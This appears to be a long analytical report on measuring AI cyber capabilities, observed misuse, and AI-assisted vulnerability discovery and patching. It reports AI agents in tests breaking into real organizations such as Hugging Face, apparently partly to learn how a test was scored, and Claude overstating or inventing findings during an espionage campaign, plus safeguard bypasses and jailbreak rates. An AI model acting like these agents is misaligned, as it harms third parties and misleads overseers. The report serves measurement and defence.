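The models worked alone in these tests, so AISI did not measure uplift, which is how much they could help a human attacker. Uplift is harder to ignore in biology, because someone has to do the laboratory work, and written tests are a poor substitute for measuring it. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report compares models with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38% on biology questions and 48% on chemistry questions. It finds that the best models are now far ahead of the experts in biology, but adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help that a trained researcher gives in a laboratory.

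The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. It was preregistered, and its primary measure was completion of the whole workflow. In the AI group, 5.2% completed it, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

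Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few completions, the trial could easily miss a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the rate, to about ten completions against five, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers later pooled the data and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chances.

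The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists. It can't show what current models would do, or whether they help people who already have laboratory training. For an indicator, the most useful part of the trial may be its design, which another team could repeat with newer models, a larger sample and the same tasks. Biology has only this one measurement of practical uplift, so at least one repeat is needed to show a trend.

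Persuasion experiments are easier to run, because participants need only talk to a model. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer. However, the study compared AI with skilled people, rather than a propagandist using AI with the same propagandist working without it. Its results suggest that a campaign could replace expensive human persuaders with cheaper AI. They don't show how many people would stop to listen outside an experiment, which probably matters more for covert influence.

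### Thresholds that developers declare

Some developers publish capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is "Critical". On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. By launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the model as meeting the threshold. According to the company, Astra can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many strongly defended targets without step-by-step human direction.

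Such a declaration can draw on evidence that outsiders lack, including internal tests of unreleased models and the opinions of experts who have worked with them. It can also come early. OpenAI's August announcement preceded the Zero Energy results by almost four months, and AISI's researchers later concluded that those results supported the Critical classification for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The declaration also required OpenAI to add safeguards before release.

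A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability doesn't measure that capability, because the statement can be true either when the model is powerful or when the tests are too weak to tell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious company would make this statement about 95% of models that have the capability and 60% of those that don't. The statement is then about 1.6 times as likely for a model that has the capability, so it should only slightly raise anyone's confidence that the capability is there. If the same company would say outright that a model meets the threshold for 90% of models that do and 10% of those that don't, that statement is 9 times as likely for a model that meets it. Because weak tests can lead to "cannot rule out" statements, a company whose tests are saturated may make precautionary declarations earlier than one with better tests, even if their models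 are equally capable.

Thresholds are also coarse, and each company sets its own and can change them. Analysts should therefore record threshold declarations as dated events, with their exact wording, rather than plot them as points on a capability curve. It is most useful to note whether an outside test later confirmed them.

### Access as a separate indicator

Astra's results would matter less if only a few trusted testers could ever use such a model. How soon everyone else gets the same ability depends partly on open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far these models lag on cyber tasks behind closed models, which people can use only through their developers. It matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks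 and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the simulated networks. That puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on short tasks, but on the network test "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, but they show the larger gap and are arguably closer to what defenders worry about.

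A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. If the frontier horizon doubles every 8 months, a model 8 months behind has half the leader's horizon. If the frontier speeds up to a doubling every 4 months, a model 4 months behind still has half. Defenders can use the lag to judge how long they have to prepare, and compare scores directly to see how much weaker the open models are today. When the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it beat GLM-5.2 and became the strongest open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model also helped with exploit development without refusing.

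Price also affects access. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost AISI an estimated \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about \$85 for the two Claude Opus models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four, but an attacker targeting thousands of poorly maintained networks may not need the best model.

For closed models, an attacker's access depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, a person making five would get at least one answer 36% of the time from Astra and 93% of the time from Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and the company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying.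 These are OpenAI's tests of its own product, so an outside team should repeat them before anyone uses the figures as a trend.

Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027, based on a lag he puts at 4 to 6 months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, AISI's range of 4 to 7 months would mean that such models appear between January and April 2027, and the older range of 6 to 10 months would mean between March and July. Both calculations assume that open developers can reproduce the large jumps of 2026 as quickly as they reproduced earlier, smaller ones. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether they will.

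## Counting the misuse of AI that has been observed

Most public evidence that attackers use AI comes from technology companies. AI developers can read their users' requests, and security teams at firms such as Google and Microsoft can examine attacks. Their threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods, are detailed and often alarming, but they are not designed as statistics. The number of cases in them is a poor measure of whether misuse is growing.

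### How companies produce the reports

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the company's usual process. Detection software, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources flag suspicious activity, and investigators review it to work out what the user was doing, identify the user if they can, and ban the accounts. The company then publishes some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes these cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. The report has 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud, but these page counts probably don't reflect how often each happens.

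A separate Anthropic study, which is closer to a statistic, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI for offensive tooling such as writing malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic could classify the next year's bans the same way and compare the shares. But these would only cover users it caught, and malware is probably easier to recognize than, say, background research on a victim.

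OpenAI counts networks, meaning groups of accounts that work together. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts the total at more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can be any size. When OpenAI announced on October 8, 2026 that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence operation, it did not disclose the number of accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. The mix of cases also varies between reports. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists eight case studies. Four are covert influence operations and none is labeled as hacking, but this does not show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

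Google combines Mandiant's investigations with its tracking of hacking groups and data from the defenses on its own platforms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google can therefore report attacks that used other companies' models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the main finding of Google's November report, a system called exploit_agent that turns patches for web software into exploits and launches them without human approval. A Google analyst told Information Age, in *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, that it was the first example "that we identified", which leaves open the possibility of earlier cases that Google did not identify.

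Microsoft also often sees attacks from the victim's side. Infosecurity Magazine links to Microsoft's finding that a Chinese state actor used AI to compromise customers of the software company ConnectWise. Such evidence is better for establishing that a break-in happened than for showing what the AI did, while the reverse is true of an AI developer's records of requests.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

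The best-known case is the campaign described in Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic said it detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the report, the group directed Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points per campaign. It also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work.

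Several security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces (such as server addresses) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more useful work out of a model than everyone else does. Critics also pointed out that the group had relied mostly on ordinary, freely available tools and had succeeded only a few times.

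Anthropic corrected one statement, that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, to say that it had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The company did not withdraw its main claims. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the campaign's way of operating had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and it published indicators of compromise for several of the new cases. This addresses Beaumont's complaint for those cases but does not help verify the original campaign.

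The figure of 80 to 90% is the hardest to use, because it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. If a campaign involved thousands of requests and half a dozen human decisions, AI took more than 99% of the actions but could have supplied a far smaller share of the skilled judgment. A victim might be able to confirm a break-in from its logs, but could rarely tell from them how the attacker divided the work between people and software. Checking that would require access to Anthropic's records. Until an outside auditor has done so, an analyst can reasonably record that AI carried out most steps under human direction, and leave the percentage out.

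### Turning reports into a series

To compare cases over time, an analyst has to record the same five facts about each one: when the activity took place, who was behind it, what they were trying to do, what AI contributed beyond existing tools, and what the result was. The table records these facts for five cases.

| Activity | Actor | Task | AI's contribution | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
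| Detected September 2025 | Suspected Chinese state group (GTG-1002) | Espionage against about 30 organizations | Carried out most steps under human direction | A small number of break-ins | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Suspected Russian state group (GTG-20006) | Espionage against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Automated much of the operation, including rebuilding malware that security products had detected | Mail records stolen from at least eight organizations | Anthropic |
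| Spring 2026 | One French-speaking activist (GTG-50029) | Data theft from political organizations and media | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw, and managed much of the work | At least four websites entered through the flaw; about 140,000 records taken from another target | Anthropic |
| Quarter before November 2026 | Unidentified, possibly Russian-speaking | Breaking into websites through newly patched flaws | Ran the sequence from patch to attack without human approval | Data stolen; number of victims not given | Help Net Security |
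| July 2025 to October 2026 | Iranian operation, probably commercial | Placing articles under false names | Edited articles and drafted pitches to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | CNA |

Reports arrive in batches, so dating cases by publication would put nine months of Anthropic's findings into September 2026 and create a false spike. Dating them by when the activity occurred avoids this, but the most recent months always look quiet until the reports about them come out. If some cases take nine months to appear, the last nine months of the series are incomplete, and an apparent decline there is weak evidence of a real one.

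Reports also overlap. The Russian group in the table stole data from hotel guests through compromised WiFi systems, and Anthropic notes that Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. An analyst who reads both reports should record one campaign. OpenAI (2025) published a phishing case in a collection and later on a separate page. The security firms Proofpoint and Volexity already tracked overlapping activity under two different names, so a careless analyst could count this one case as four.

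The AI's contribution is the most difficult entry because it depends on what the attacker would have managed without AI. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, but has no comparison group, so its conclusions rest on investigators' knowledge of how similar operations used to work. It helps to record autonomy and added ability separately. A group of Chinese-speaking operators in the same report ran AI agents around the clock, with a high degree of autonomy, to look for unknown flaws. But two of the operators were students in computer and communication engineering, and one of those two had interned at a security company, so they may not have depended on AI for their skills. The Iranian operation is low on both counts, since any competent editor could have done the work, though perhaps not as cheaply. When a report gives no basis for judging, the entry should be "unknown". Two people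 should code each case independently, because if they often disagree, a trend in this column may reflect who coded the cases more than what the attackers did.

Outcomes range from no effect to serious harm. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. OpenAI found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centers had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. But the Russian operation it exposed in October 2026 had set up a fake research institute in Latin America and had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest level of a scale that researchers use, the first time it had given any operation that rating, according to CNA. The operators' own accounts of their success are unreliable, because they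 also asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

An analyst should also record the number of victims, because one case can involve one organization or hundreds. Anthropic described a criminal who broke into a single software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A series can count this as one case, one break-in or about 200 affected organizations, as long as it uses the same unit throughout.

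### Why more cases need not mean more misuse

The number of published cases depends on the companies as well as the attackers. If $N$ is the number of users, $m$ the share who misuse the model, $d$ the share of those whom investigators detect, and $p$ the share of detected cases that the company publishes, the expected number of published cases is

$$C = N \times m \times d \times p$$

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom one in 100,000 misuses the model. It detects 20% of these 1,000 people and publishes 5% of the cases it detects, which gives 10 published cases. A year later it has 200 million users and detects 30% of misusers. It still publishes 5% of detected cases, so it now publishes 30, although the same share of users misuse the model. Even after dividing by the number of users, the rate rises by half, from 0.10 to 0.15 published cases per million users, because detection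 improved.

Detection of misuse probably changes over time. In a passage from *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* quoted by Schneier (2025), OpenAI describes AI as a "force multiplier" for its investigators. Better models could therefore increase the number of published cases even if attackers gained nothing from them. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, so the drop from ten cases in its June 2025 report to eight in its February 2026 report doesn't show that misuse fell by a fifth.

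A developer could estimate how much misuse it misses by comparing two ways of finding it. Suppose automated detection finds 200 offending accounts, outside tips lead to 50, and 25 accounts appear on both lists. Automated detection then caught half of the accounts found through tips. If it catches half of all offending accounts, the total is about 400, of which the two lists together contain 225. This method, called capture-recapture, is used by ecologists to count animals and assumes that the two ways of finding misuse are independent. Careful attackers who escape one are likely to escape the other, so the true total is probably higher. Even so, an underestimate made the same way every year would be more useful than a list of selected cases.

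The number of users or accounts examined is the right denominator for measuring how common misuse is, and the number of requests examined is the right one for measuring how much of a model's activity is malicious. The two measures can give very different results. In one incident reported by Help Net Security, a botnet with leaked credentials made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours. Stolen credentials also make a count of accounts less reliable, because the attacker's activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys.

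OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Each developer then sees only part of the operation, which may look harmless by itself, and two developers may report the same operation as separate cases.

Open-weight models are the largest gap in these counts. When an attacker runs a model on their own computers, no developer receives the requests, so there is no account to flag or ban. Investigators have to infer its use from what the attacker leaves behind. Google found exploit_agent, which could use local models as well as commercial ones, on a server that its operator had left exposed. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. Google didn't think the criminal had used Gemini, and it inferred the use of AI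 from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. That is reasonable evidence, but an attacker could remove it by tidying the code.

This gap can make a series misleading. If a developer improves its safeguards and half of its malicious users switch to open-weight models, its count of misuse falls even if those users carry out as many attacks as before. Misuse of commercial models can also be mistaken for misuse of other models. Sellers of a criminal service called Xanthorox advertised it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards the sellers had bypassed. Analysts should not rely on an attacker's claim about which model is in use.

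The companies' verdicts are not a substitute for data either. Earlier in 2026, Google saw no "paradigm shift" in how the most capable hacking groups used AI, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. In November it announced one, and it expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months. A "paradigm shift" has no agreed threshold, though the later judgment may well be right, since exploit_agent is a real change. The share of Mandiant's investigations in which AI carried out at least one stage of the attack would be more informative. This indicator would have a denominator, include attacks with open-weight models when they left traces, and not depend on which cases Google found most interesting. It would still describe only organizations that hire Mandiant.

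### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents cover more than one company's users, but they depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Human editors check each submission, which improves quality but slows the work, and coverage is skewed toward English-language media and prominent events. The OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. A difference that large comes from the method of counting, so joining the two series or comparing their levels would be misleading.

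Both databases show a sharp rise, which is some evidence of a real increase. But journalists have also become much more interested in AI, and that would raise both counts. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organizations that reported AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, although the affected organizations reported more incidents each. The survey probably includes many failures of companies' own systems, so it doesn't refute the databases, but it does show that one measure of "AI incidents" can stay flat while another rises by half.

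The databases also mix misuse with malfunction. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include scammers who impersonated a Chinese actor with deepfake videos, and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok after its developer relaxed its filters. Only the first is an attack, so an analyst using these data to measure offense would have to select the entries in which someone used AI to harm others and code them as above. Totals for past years also change as editors add cases, so each figure needs a retrieval date.

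### Intrusions by developers' own agents

Some of the most serious AI break-ins of 2026 involved no malicious user. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

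These incidents are realized offense, because the agents entered real systems without permission, but they are not misuse. Nobody asked the agents to attack those organizations, and banning accounts would not have prevented the attacks. An analyst who adds the incidents to the misuse series will attribute to criminals capabilities that so far only developers may have. Leaving them out would omit some of the clearest evidence of what AI agents can do to real networks. They need a separate category, measured in organizations entered per test run. Counting agents instead would turn the attack on Hugging Face into 700 incidents. The category should also include incidents from outside testers such as AISI, whose agents acted against real people that summer.

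In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, the most capable ones it had. Yet Mythos 5 was among the models that broke into real organizations during the company's tests. A count of misuse would put Mythos at zero, because it includes only what attackers did with the models they could get. Incidents during tests may give earlier warning, since developers test new models before attackers can use them. Developers also keep records of what their agents did during tests, so an outside investigator with access to those records can check how much of the work the AI did. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check this for GTG-1002.

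## Counting vulnerabilities found and fixed with AI

AI developers also publish figures on how their models help defenders, and many of these are counts of vulnerabilities. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed on its public dashboard 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software and 629 flaws that maintainers had patched. Both numbers describe the same program, but the first is about 60 times the second, so anyone judging whether defense is gaining has to decide which stage of the work to count.

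### From a candidate to a released fix

| Stage | What the count includes | Who usually publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate found | Crashes and suspected flaws that nobody has checked | The company running the model |
| Confirmed | Candidates that a reviewer has reproduced | The same company, sometimes using outside reviewers |
| Reported | Reports sent to the maintainer | The company, and some maintainers |
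| Fix written | Patches that stop the known attack | Competition organizers and companies |
| Fix accepted | Patches that maintainers have added to their code | The project, in its public code history |
| Fix released | Fixes in a version that users can install | The project, in release notes and security advisories |

A count at the first stage is a weak measure of protection. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any checking. The company can raise that number by running the model for longer, but no user is safer until someone fixes the flaw and the user installs the fix. Other people may also know about a flaw that is waiting to be fixed. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, say that other researchers have repeatedly rediscovered bugs that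 AI tools had already found, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A large number of unfixed candidates is arguably better evidence of what the models could do for an attacker than of how well users are protected.

Counts at the last stage are also incomplete. Many analysts count CVEs, entries in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI points out that these exclude flaws that someone has found but not yet disclosed. Maintainers also fix some flaws without publishing an advisory.

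### A competition with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, so a company that scans it can't say what share it found. Competition organizers can calculate that share because they plant the flaws themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), a research paper on the competition, teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the August 2024 semifinal. In the final a year later, they found 54 and patched 43.

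The success rates reported for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) depend on the denominator. In the final, the systems found 54 of the known vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* divides by 70 known vulnerabilities, which gives 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%, which fit the 63 challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The results page describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. The equivalent semifinal figures were 37% found and 25% patched, so the systems improved a great deal, although the final used different software.

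DARPA's figure of about \$152 per successful task covers more than patches. A task could also be a demonstration that triggers a flaw or a verdict on a bug report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven finalists spent \$359,000 on computing in the final. They patched 43 planted flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws, which works out to about \$6,600 per patch. This includes all the searching and the work that teams duplicated, so it is too high for a single efficient system, but it better reflects what the competition as a whole spent per patch.

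The final measured whether systems could write fixes, not whether maintainers would accept them. The systems also found 18 real flaws, one of which maintainers had found and patched in parallel. DARPA later offered \$1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important software, and tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026.

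Google has published figures for two separate programs. Its Big Sleep agent looks for flaws, and Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* describes an early batch of 20 whose details Google withheld until maintainers could fix them. Google DeepMind (2025) said that CodeMender, which writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The 72 is the more useful number because it counts fixes rather than discoveries. Calculating an acceptance rate would also require the number of fixes CodeMender proposed. Big Sleep's 20 findings can't be used for this because they come from a different program. One Big Sleep case shows a direct benefit. According to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind's New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*, Google said that the agent found a critical flaw in the database SQLite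 and thwarted efforts to exploit it.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the open-source part of the company's Daybreak program, in which engineers help write patches and review the AI's findings before maintainers see them. At the launch in June 2026, OpenAI said that more than 30 projects had committed to take part. This figure counts participants, and a project can take part without receiving a fix.

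### Project Glasswing, stage by stage

Anthropic discloses more stages than the others. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing to let about 50 partners search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table compares the open-source figures from November with those in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and in the first version of the dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

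| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6-fold |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2-fold |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5-fold |
| Reported and not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0-fold |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% | 2.0-fold |

Patch counts grew much faster than candidate counts, which is encouraging. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from May to November, leaving maintainers with more unfinished work.

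By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates (17% of the total) and confirmed 6,009 of them (94%). Anthropic had reported 1,862 of the confirmed flaws (31%) to maintainers, along with another 3,225 findings that had not been independently checked. Including the unchecked findings would wrongly raise the share of confirmed flaws reported from 31% to 85%. Maintainers had acknowledged 71% of the 5,087 reports.

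In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before disclosure, some patches had gone unannounced, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, though some may have been duplicates, which would lower that share. Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 of 530 reported serious flaws that had already been patched, so it doesn't show how long the rest would take.

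Outsiders have arrived at different totals. Anthropic keeps a separate ledger of individual findings, in which VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, just 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) made that lower figure its main news. But the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period, based on the September figure in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic. The ledger therefore probably misses many fixes, and 217 is a poor basis for calling the project a failure. Still, the 629 is Anthropic's own claim, and critics have reason to want it itemized. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objected in June that the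 company was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

### Duplicates, trivial flaws and bad fixes

The ledger had two findings marked as duplicates in September and about 1,670 in November. Duplicates are therefore about 23% of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, a better estimate of the rate than VulnCheck's 4.4%, which is a share of all findings, including those not in the ledger. Anthropic stopped counting these duplicates as reports, so its November report total was lower than October's. Removing duplicates also raises the share of reports that maintainers have patched, even if no one writes a new patch. The 94% confirmation rate still includes duplicates of known flaws, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another firm,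 AISLE, had supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report.

Severity ratings are another weakness. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A chart of "serious vulnerabilities found" would show nearly twice as many if it used Claude's ratings instead of the maintainers'.

The most detailed check comes from curl, a data transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by lead developer Stenberg, describes the results of joining a new Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. On November 5, the project received reports of 45 vulnerabilities, all but one of which Anthropic's analysis rated as low severity. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not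 to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The scanner looks much better in Anthropic's own check of an early version. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, examined 97 findings. They found 85 that met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 genuine duplicates and one invalid report. This is compatible with the curl result because the testers looked only at findings rated high or critical, across 48 projects, while curl is among the most thoroughly tested C programs and has recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. The scanner's accuracy also depends on whether all bugs count or only vulnerabilities. Of the 45 curl reports, 41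 (91%) identified a real bug, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, and a count of vulnerabilities should include only the latter.

False reports used to be the main burden on maintainers. Stenberg says that these have practically disappeared since spring 2026 and that the harder problem now is the large number of accurate reports, each hundreds of lines long. On October 26, curl began to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help. He concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. More discovery has thus made some of curl's users slightly less safe in the short run, even though a higher count of findings would look like progress.

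Released fixes also need checking. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a batch of fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions and similar mistakes. A count of fixes should therefore mark any that a later release had to repair. Otherwise, the faulty fix and its replacement will be counted as two gains.

### Has the bottleneck moved?

Anthropic claimed in May that the limit on progress is now verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than finding them. OpenAI said much the same in June. Both companies sell models that find vulnerabilities, but the evidence from open-source software mostly supports their claim. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than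 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with the service that curl joined, which removes the queue at Anthropic by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

One explanation is that a working exploit is easier to confirm than a sound defense. An exploit shows that at least one input breaks the program, and a single run can prove it. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done", because an engineer can verify it right away. A patch has to stop every input that could trigger the flaw without breaking anything users rely on. Tests can show that a patch fails but can rarely prove that it is complete. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems took 45 minutes on average to write a patch, whereas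 Stenberg found that only some of the patches proposed for curl were almost exactly right and that most fixes took human effort. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, now offers some customers AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), which suggests that reviewing patches takes longer than writing them.

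This explanation is incomplete. Many of the curl reports came with code that reproduced the problem, but the maintainers still had to decide whether it could hurt anyone, which requires knowing how people use the program. Some of the backlog may also be findings not worth fixing, in which case the count of 37,966 candidates overstates how serious the bottleneck is.

The strongest counterevidence comes from organizations that fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies repairing their own software, without relying on volunteers or a disclosure process.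 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. According to Hackaday, Microsoft credits AI-driven bug hunting for the volume.

The number of fixes can therefore grow more than tenfold within a year when an organization has the staff and controls the code. These figures don't include the number of known flaws that remain unfixed. Microsoft's backlog could have grown even in a month when it fixed 1,400 flaws, if its tools found 2,000 new ones.

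An indicator that allows for this would group reports by the month in which maintainers received them. It would count only distinct flaws that maintainers consider serious, and record the share that had a released fix after 90 days. Neither running a model for longer nor reporting the same flaw twice would raise that share. Anthropic's ledger already records severity ratings and patch dates for many findings, so the company could publish such a series if it first reconciled the ledger with its dashboard.

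## Comparing time-to-exploit with the time it takes to patch

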